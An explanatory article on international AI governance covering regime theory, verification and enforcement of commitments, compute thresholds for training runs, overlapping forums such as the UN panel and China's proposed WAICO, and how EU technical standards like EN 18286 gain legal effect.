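# Global AI governance: overlapping forums, divergent standards and the problem of verifying commitments

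## What makes an international commitment enforceable

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and technical standards through which states try to influence how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence. It has no central authority. The United Nations, the OECD (whose members are mostly rich democracies), the Group of Seven and the Council of Europe have all issued principles, declarations or treaties on AI, and standards bodies write technical specifications. Most of these are voluntary, and very few include a way to check whether a government has kept its commitments.

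Enforcing a commitment between states takes several steps. A forum must adopt a rule, and a standard must make its terms measurable. Someone must observe what the parties do, someone must judge whether the evidence shows a breach, and the violator must then face consequences. If any step fails, the rule is unenforceable. Even a carefully drafted limit does little if nobody can see who exceeds it, or if no government will act on clear proof of a breach.

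### Regimes and regime complexes

Political scientists call the arrangements for governing one issue a regime. The usual definition, from Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge". Expectations are the important part because a treaty that nobody expects the others to follow is not much of a regime, whatever its legal status.

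Many issues fall under several international regimes at once. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor identified five sets of international arrangements that affect who owns seeds and plant genes, including a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. No one had the authority to decide which should prevail when they conflicted. Raustiala and Victor used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no agreed hierarchy. AI also has a regime complex, and a government that dislikes a rule in one forum can often point to a weaker rule in another.

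### Obligation, precision and delegation

Some international agreements look much more like law than others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures the difference along three dimensions, which are all matters of degree and can vary independently.

Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds a state. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects an embassy's archives everywhere and at all times, without conditions. By contrast, the signatories of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on European security, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, to indicate that it created no legal duties. Many agreements fall in between. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

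Precision is how exactly the wording specifies what a state must do. Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits the parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, and it is hard to name a fact that would prove a breach. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, has detailed rules. A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour, who may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55.

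Delegation means that states give a third party authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, can take a complaint to a panel, which rules on it. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority.

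Abbott and colleagues also sort well-known arrangements by their scores on the three dimensions. A selection:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan for sustainable development | Low | High | Moderate |
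| Helsinki Final Act; technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

Two of these rows are directly relevant to AI. Technical standards are precise but not binding by themselves, so they can provide a rule's measurable terms but not the duty to follow it. The arms control treaties, probably the nearest precedent for limits on AI development, score low on delegation because the superpowers wrote exact, binding limits but kept the power to interpret them.

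Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) uses "hard law" to mean binding, precise obligations that a third party can interpret or apply. Law is soft if it is non-binding, vague, or gives no third party the authority to monitor, interpret or enforce it. The paper notes that many lawyers prefer a simple distinction between binding and non-binding law. That distinction has a drawback for studying enforcement, because it groups a binding treaty full of vague promises with a detailed one that has a court to apply it.

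Governments have good reasons to choose soft law. Shaffer and Pollack note that it is quicker to negotiate, requires states to give up less sovereignty, and lets the parties revise the terms as they learn more. Being able to revise the terms matters a lot for AI because the technology changes so fast. Hard law makes commitments more credible, because a state that breaks them does more harm to its reputation and sometimes faces legal sanctions. Soft commitments can also be made harder later. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding convention in very general language, and the much more exact Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

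Shaffer and Pollack also pass on a distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, whatever the reason, but the rule is effective only if it changed that conduct. A ban on something that no state planned to do would therefore have perfect compliance and no effect.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) described its aim as detecting a breach early enough for the other parties to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The panel said the chance of success depends partly on drafting, because violations are easier to detect when obligations are worded precisely.

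Judging evidence is a separate job from gathering it, and can fail even when the gathering has gone well. The panel noted that international bodies may do the checking, but that states themselves are ultimately responsible for deciding whether a state has complied. They may not believe one another. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade many of its own allies, who came to trust American evidence less in general. Roberts adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment.

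Enforcement means imposing consequences on a party found to have broken its commitment. Under international law, a state that causes injury by a breach owes restitution or, failing that, compensation or an apology. If it refuses, the injured state may retaliate within limits, for instance by suspending aid. Even the WTO relies on retaliation by the injured member. Its panels cannot punish a member that ignores a ruling, but they can authorise the winning side to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value.

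The American strategist Fred Iklé thought arms control experts paid too little attention to this last step. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains from cheating. Iklé's 1961 essay, which Roberts revisits, distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly because a state gains if its cheating goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, but they also burden the injured side with higher defence spending and the risk of an arms race.

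Agreements with many members are harder to enforce because a violation that threatens only some of them may not produce a coalition willing to punish it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern parties to the NPT showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states were similarly unconcerned about Iraq.

One reasonable objection is that this puts too much weight on punishment. Abbott and colleagues argue that law does not need a central enforcer and that states also keep commitments out of concern for reciprocity and reputation. That seems right for most rules most of the time. But these concerns are less reassuring where one secret violation could bring a large and lasting advantage, the case that worries people who want binding limits on AI.

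### Compute and model weights

"Compute" refers both to the chips that train and run AI models and to the amount of calculation they do. Developers keep the chips in data centres, buildings that can hold many thousands of them. Fast connections between the chips let them work together on one task.

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the model's output is useless. The chips then adjust the weights repeatedly, using a huge body of text, images or other data, until the output improves. Developers call this first stage pre-training. Further training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference can use the same chips but make different demands on them. The *Inference Performance Index* (November 2026)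 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Large training runs take numbers of them that mean little without an example. Suppose that a chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a round figure for illustration. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy one such chip for more than 6,000 years. With 25,000 chips the time is

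10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about three months. That is an industrial undertaking, with buildings and a power supply to match.

Regulators favor training compute, counted in FLOP, as a rough proxy for AI ability because Epoch AI and others find that models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress in algorithms among the main difficulties for verification, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. It also warns that future agreements may need to cover inference and the later stages of training, which a limit on pre-training would miss. A fixed threshold covers more models over time.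 Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

Unlike chips, a model's weights are a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original, costs almost nothing to make and leaves the original in place. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors can therefore look for a large number of chips during training, but they have much less to look for afterwards.

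### A hypothetical rule for training runs

A rule that no state may allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP without notifying the others would be modest by the standards of arms control. It would only require states to share information, and would not ban any model or set a safety test.

The forum that adopts the rule has to decide who "the others" are, whether the duty is legally binding, and whether a state can withdraw if it judges that its supreme interests are at stake, as most arms control treaties allow. If a rival forum sets a different notification threshold, someone has to decide which one applies.

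An enforceable commitment also needs precise wording. The term "training run", for example, is ambiguous when a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and another 0.3 × 10^26 for later stages, because the state owes a notification only if those count as one run. A standard would have to settle that, along with how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and whether notice is due before the run starts or only once it crosses the threshold. It would also have to specify which state is responsible when a company from one country trains a model in another.

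Notifications reveal only the runs that governments choose to declare, so the rule depends on somebody being able to detect the others. Outsiders already have rough methods for identifying large models that developers release. Epoch AI looks for models above 10^25 FLOP by reviewing releases from developers known to have enough hardware, and by searching benchmark results for scores that match those of known large models. Neither method would find a secret model. A secret run could also be split among several less conspicuous sites. Five sites with 5,000 chips each would match the 25,000 in the example above if the connections between them were good enough, and Scher and Thiergart expect a state evading a limit to spread its training out in this way.

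If the other parties find a suspicious cluster of chips, its owner may reply that the chips were serving customers, or that the training run stopped at 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP. The parties would need an agreed process for evaluating that answer, preferably run by someone other than the accuser.

The penalty may be the hardest part to design. If a state fails to submit a required notification, the obvious remedy is to make it submit one late, which is the kind of restorative measure Iklé distrusted. The state would disclose only what it should have disclosed at the start, and it would still have the model. Ordering it to delete the weights would not help much, since nobody could be sure that every copy was gone. To deter a violation, the other parties would have to threaten a penalty that outweighs the value of a secret head start, and be willing to accept the harm that imposing it would do to them.

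## How overlapping AI forums arise and what the overlap does

A government that wanted to propose this notification rule would first have to choose among many forums. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg's 2025 study covers more than a hundred international institutions with a role in AI governance. This arrangement grew without an overall plan over about a decade, as existing organisations took up AI, groups of states set up new bodies with partners they preferred, and states outside those groups responded with bodies of their own.

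### Why there are so many forums

AI raises issues that many international organisations already handled, so they could start work on it without a new treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The Group of Seven began talks called the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe AI as "a set of loosely connected problems". Some of the fragmentation is therefore harmless. Weapons negotiators, for example, have little need to coordinate with the people who write risk-management standards for businesses.

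International officials also compete for the work. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies fight over mandates as donor money shrinks. According to Oweke, they lobby governments to support positions that would strengthen their own mandates at other agencies' expense.

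Governments that set up a new forum can choose who else belongs to it. Fifteen countries launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 and tied membership to human rights and shared democratic values. The United States has also picked its partners for Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains. Members of such clubs can cooperate more closely than members of a universal body because they already agree on a lot. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and narrower common ground in wider groups. But states outside a club have little reason to follow its rules. China does not belong to GPAI, and Roberts and colleagues saw this as a sign that two separate systems of AI governance were forming.

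States that dislike an institution's rules, or cannot join it, sometimes create a rival. Morse and Keohane's *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) calls this competitive regime creation, and distinguishes it from regime shifting, in which dissatisfied states take the issue to another existing institution. Creating an institution takes more effort, but the founders write the membership rules, the agenda and the voting procedure. China moved towards creating one in stages. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

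Declarations are also easy to sign. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with the agency on its proposed policy tools. The others faced no consequences because the recommendation is not binding. Vague wording makes signing even easier. All members of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, Russia and the European Union, support "fairness" in AI. Yet Roberts and colleagues note that the EU took this as a reason to ban facial recognition technologies, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. A government that can sign a text without changing any policy has little reason to refuse or to ask whether another forum has already produced a similar one.

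### What regime theory predicts

Raustiala and Victor's study of plant genes also predicts how a regime complex behaves. Negotiators in a crowded field never start from scratch, because earlier agreements have settled some questions and created groups that want them to stay settled. Governments forum shop, taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the result they want. Separate negotiations then produce rules that conflict where they overlap. States tend to resolve these conflicts as they apply the rules, and the formal texts stay broad.

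International rules on plant genes show how forums come to overlap and what the overlap does. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources and calls for the benefits from using them to be shared fairly. This suited developing countries, which have much of the world's plant diversity. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect new plant varieties through patents or some other effective system, which suited countries with large seed companies. A country that belongs to both has to reconcile the two sets of rules in its own law.

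Overlap does not always lead to this kind of conflict. The UN Security Council, for example, has endorsed rules on terrorist financing that came from the Financial Action Task Force, a much smaller body. Trade has hundreds of regional agreements, but governments negotiate them with the World Trade Organization's rules as a common reference. The outcome seems to depend on whether some institutions accept the authority of others and whether they divide up the work.

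### Mapping the AI institutions

AI governance has little hierarchy or division of labour. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* maps the field from 2015 to 2024 on four dimensions. Roughly, scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ, density is how closely packed and linked they are, and hierarchy is whether some have authority over others. Geith's 2025 study with Lundgren and Tallberg coded each institution's features and its relations to the rest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), summarises that study as finding no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

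Geith and colleagues looked at how institutions relate to one another, but not at what they stand for. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to fill that gap in June 2026. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and read a public document for each. They then scored the emphasis that each document places on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores in an index:

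orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored breadth of membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. A formalisation score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. A selection of their results:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
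| China's proposed organisation (WAICO) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western-led bodies tend to restrict membership and emphasise rights and safety. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the African Union also restrict membership but emphasise development. Only China's proposed organisation and China's 2023 initiative are open to any state and strongly emphasise sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that China designed the organisation to fill this gap.

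The scores are less reliable than they look. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a document that stressed all five equally would score +1. UNESCO's score is +1, so it may reflect balance rather than a lean towards sovereignty. The sample also mixes a detailed law with statements of a few pages. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently, and they did not test whether independent coders would agree.

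Whether that position is empty also depends on which bodies Guey and colleagues left out. They did not score the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with near-universal membership that works on closing the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency that would fall near the centre of their scale, which is plausible but untested. The evidence was weakest for their most important case, the Chinese organisation, because it did not exist yet and they coded it from a proposal.

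### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

A month after the proposal, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced beforehand that it would join. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight more states that had signed by early August, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia. None of the 37 belongs to the OECD or the European Union, and India is not among them.

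Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. Its four purposes are to develop AI that is available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address risks while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The organisation covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help build skills, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also meant to align its own work with the UN's.

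A Council of all the member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the members. The provisions Magliveras describes do not give any state a veto. Members pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The organisation may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

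Guey and colleagues had made three predictions, which are mostly correct under the agreement. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries, and most do. They expected no test of values for membership, and any state may apply, though the Council must approve applications. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and only a few states, including Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both. But their formalisation score is already out of date. The agreement provides for a charter, a secretariat, contributions, voting rules and a defined membership, which would raise the score from 1 to about 5 on paper.

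The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to *Beijing Daily* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the business news outlet Yicai (2026) said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members. The agreement therefore still appeared to need two more ratifications at that point. Magliveras worries about it starting with just three members, because two of them would make a quorum and could decide everything if they agreed.

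The powers Magliveras describes would not let the organisation inspect a data centre, rule on a dispute or punish a member. Magliveras thinks it could still produce binding principles, but that seems some way off, since its members have so far agreed mainly to share technology and training. Guey and colleagues consider it more "a caucus with an address" than a rival set of rules, a place where developing countries could agree on a position and take it to larger forums. The agreement's emphasis on capacity building fits that reading fairly well. But the organisation's functions also include aligning technical standards, and SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

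### The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

The UN has the widest membership of any forum, and in August 2025 its General Assembly set up two AI bodies with Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and must present its findings each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Neither body can adopt binding rules, and Magliveras says governments are not discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI.

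The panel has forty experts. Oweke compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment and requires governments to approve the summary. The AI panel reports every year and can issue short briefs in between, so it can keep up with the technology better, but its reports get less review. Governments argued over its independence. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel and more say in nominating experts, and richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of the forty experts work mainly for large American ones. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should set its own rules of procedure.

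The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The participants did not share a basic vocabulary. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

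Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the divide is not simply between the West and the rest. Japan had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in February 2025, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A government may leave human rights out of its statement in one forum because it has already made the commitment in another, or because it wants to keep the discussion on something else. Access to AI technology was the most consistent theme in Geneva. According to EJIL: Talk!, it is the area most likely to produce real commitments, while the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

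The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they have a harder job than their predecessors because they must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. The first co-chairs reported that states still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

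### How overlap affects a commitment

To take hypothetical thresholds, suppose that governments at the UN dialogue endorsed reporting training runs above 10^26 FLOP, while WAICO's members agreed to report only those above 10^27. A state in both bodies could train a model at 5 × 10^26, tell nobody, and truthfully say that it follows an international transparency rule. Its critics would cite the lower threshold, and because no court or senior body could settle the argument, the state's obligation would be less clear than under either rule alone.

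Roberts and colleagues point out that companies can also shop among forums, because at least four international organisations write AI standards. Forum shopping favours large states, which can found a new body, as China did, or threaten to move to another forum. Small states mostly have to choose among the forums that others offer.

When the EU helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, it had to make sure that the text would not conflict with its own AI Act, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report from ENSURED, a research project on global governance. The older rule limited what the new one could contain, as Raustiala and Victor would predict. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 and the WAICO agreement less than two years later. The two do not obviously conflict today, but they might if WAICO's Council starts to align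 its members' governance rules.

Attending all these meetings requires staff. In July 2026, a government that wanted a say in both main projects had to send one delegation to Geneva on the 6th and another to Shanghai ten days later. Both subjects require some technical knowledge, and a small foreign ministry may have one person covering AI and the rest of digital policy. Roberts and colleagues raise the same concern about civil society groups, which often cannot afford to take part in several forums. The states and companies with the most staff can follow every negotiation and notice when a text in one forum undermines a text in another.

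Overlap also has advantages. Governments stuck in one forum can make progress in another, which matters when relations between the biggest powers are as bad as they are now. A small group can also try out an idea that a universal body would never have taken up. The OECD's principles are probably the best example in AI. Its members wrote them in 2019, and the G20 then adopted principles drawn from them, so China and Russia supported a text that neither had negotiated at the OECD. The G7's Hiroshima process also drew on work by the OECD and GPAI.

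Very few AI forums measure whether their members changed anything, which weakens the case for experimentation. Without measured results to learn from, governments mostly copy one another's wording rather than what worked. Having several forums does protect against the failure of any one of them. If the UN talks collapse in 2027, the OECD and the Group of Seven will still be there. But that helps little if the remaining forums exclude the states whose cooperation matters most.

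### One agency or many

Guterres and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a single powerful agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The best argument for a single agency follows from the problems above. A notification rule needs one threshold, one definition of a training run and one office that receives the notifications. One set of inspectors could build up expertise, and a state could not avoid them by joining a friendlier body. Small countries would have only one set of meetings to attend.

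Such an agency might not need every country to join at the start. Roberts and colleagues oppose creating one, but they accept that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated, so agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks.

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of environmental, trade and security institutions to set out the trade-offs of centralising AI governance. A central body is more efficient and has more political weight, but it tends to be slow, and brittle when circumstances change. It also faces a dilemma over membership, because strict rules deter states and weak rules achieve little. Cihon, Maas and Kemp are less hostile to forum shopping than most writers, because it lets states bypass an institution that works badly. They argue that much depends on the design, and that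 a poorly designed central body that nobody can change could be worse than fragmentation.

Roberts and colleagues oppose creating a new central agency. They argue that AI policy is loosely defined and that an agency covering all of it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it. Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen the present "weak regime complex" by having institutions align their targets, share information, form partnerships and create ways to resolve conflicts. They suggest that the OECD could provide expert guidance for now, perhaps at the G20's request, as it has done on international tax, but admit that some states may ignore an organisation that is mostly European.

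Part of their argument is stronger against an agency for all of AI than against one for large training runs. They say that AI does not face the same material bottlenecks as nuclear technology. That is true of most uses of AI, but training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. They also wrote in early 2024 that AI lacked the decades of international scientific cooperation that led to the IPCC. That is still true, though the new UN panel is a start.

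Kerry and colleagues go further and see the diversity as a strength. They want a network of institutions like the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. They argue that technology this new calls for rapid adjustment and that no single government or body has enough expertise. Their model is the loose set of organisations that have successfully run the internet's technical standards for decades without a central authority.

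The comparison has a serious weakness when applied to binding limits. Internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the others. A state that secretly ignores a limit on AI training may gain an advantage, and it loses nothing unless it is caught. A network works well when everyone benefits from doing the same thing, but less well when each party wants the others to hold back while it goes ahead. Kerry and colleagues partly concede this in saying that any broad agreement on military AI has to go through the United States and China.

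Climate policy is the main real-world test of the decentralised approach. After the 2009 UN conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a substantial treaty, governments put less effort into a central regime and encouraged action by states, cities and companies. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Roberts and colleagues cite research that found the boldest climate pledges to be the most credible. Projected warming has fallen since then, although much of the drop is due to cheap solar panels and batteries. Global emissions are still higher than they were in 2009, and some governments and companies have gone back on their promises.

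The evidence from climate is therefore mixed, and it applies imperfectly to AI. Roberts and colleagues note that AI governance involves more competition between states and more disagreement over values. Emissions are also easier to check, because outsiders can estimate them from a country's fuel use. A state that cheats a little on emissions does not gain a decisive lead over its rivals, so a pledge-based system can tolerate some cheating, which an agreement on the most advanced AI perhaps could not.

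The ozone regime is a better precedent for those who want central rules. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, which left governments with no alternative forum to turn to, and its parties have phased out nearly all of those chemicals. The phase-out was easier because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes became available fairly quickly. AI also has few leading producers, but they have no substitute to sell, and their governments want them to outcompete foreign rivals.

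The IAEA's history is a reason for caution about when to found a similar agency for AI. States created the IAEA in 1957, but Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its authority came from an agreement among the major powers about what they wanted to prevent, which its inspectors could not have produced. An AI agency founded today would start without such an agreement and would probably spend its first years on research, training and technical help, much like the work WAICO's members have planned.

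## How technical standards for AI diverge

Whichever forum adopted the notification rule, someone would still have to define a training run and say how to count its FLOP. Diplomats usually leave that work to standards committees. A technical standard sets out agreed terms, requirements or test methods. Companies can normally ignore a standard, but that gets much harder when a law, contract or trade agreement refers to it.

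### Who writes AI standards

The main bodies differ a good deal in who gets to decide:

| Body | Who decides | An example of its work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (global) | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (European) | European national standards bodies | EN 18286 (2026), on quality management under the AI Act |
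| IEEE, an association of engineers | Individual engineers or member organisations | IEEE 7001 (2021), on the transparency of autonomous systems |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies taking part | Y.3172 (2019), on machine learning in telecoms networks |
| NIST, a US government agency | The agency, after public consultation | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) |
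| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Chinese government bodies, companies and researchers | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2024) |

ISO and IEC are the two global bodies for industrial and electrical standards, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. ISO passes a draft if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The United States, China and Luxembourg each have one vote.

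Most people who write the drafts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. Experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, examined a sample of the committee's members and found that 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to *Big tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

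The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. It also confirmed that its digital department had no documents showing which organisations the experts work for, although the Commission decides whether a standard gains legal force. On 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman nevertheless announced, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a request for the Commission to be more open.

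### One standard from draft to legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance with EU law. Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements and standards bodies have filled in the technical detail.

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. A quality management system consists mostly of written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reports, with named people responsible for them.

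The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The Commission's AI Office found that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard and an obvious candidate, did not fully match the Act, as the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI according to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people a system affects. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, therefore wrote a new text.

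The draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025). At this stage national standards bodies consult the public, submit comments and vote. Normally the committee then revises the text and holds a second, formal vote. A week earlier, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had described a temporary shortcut for AI. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and the comments would be left for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the measures to speed up the work could undermine consensus. The shortcut saves months, but a flaw that a reviewer finds may be published and given legal effect before anyone corrects it.

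CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Adoption gave it no special legal status, which a standard gains only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must first assess whether the text meets the law's requirements and the original request. It decided to use its own staff for this, and about a dozen officials had practised on the full set of drafts in February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first request.

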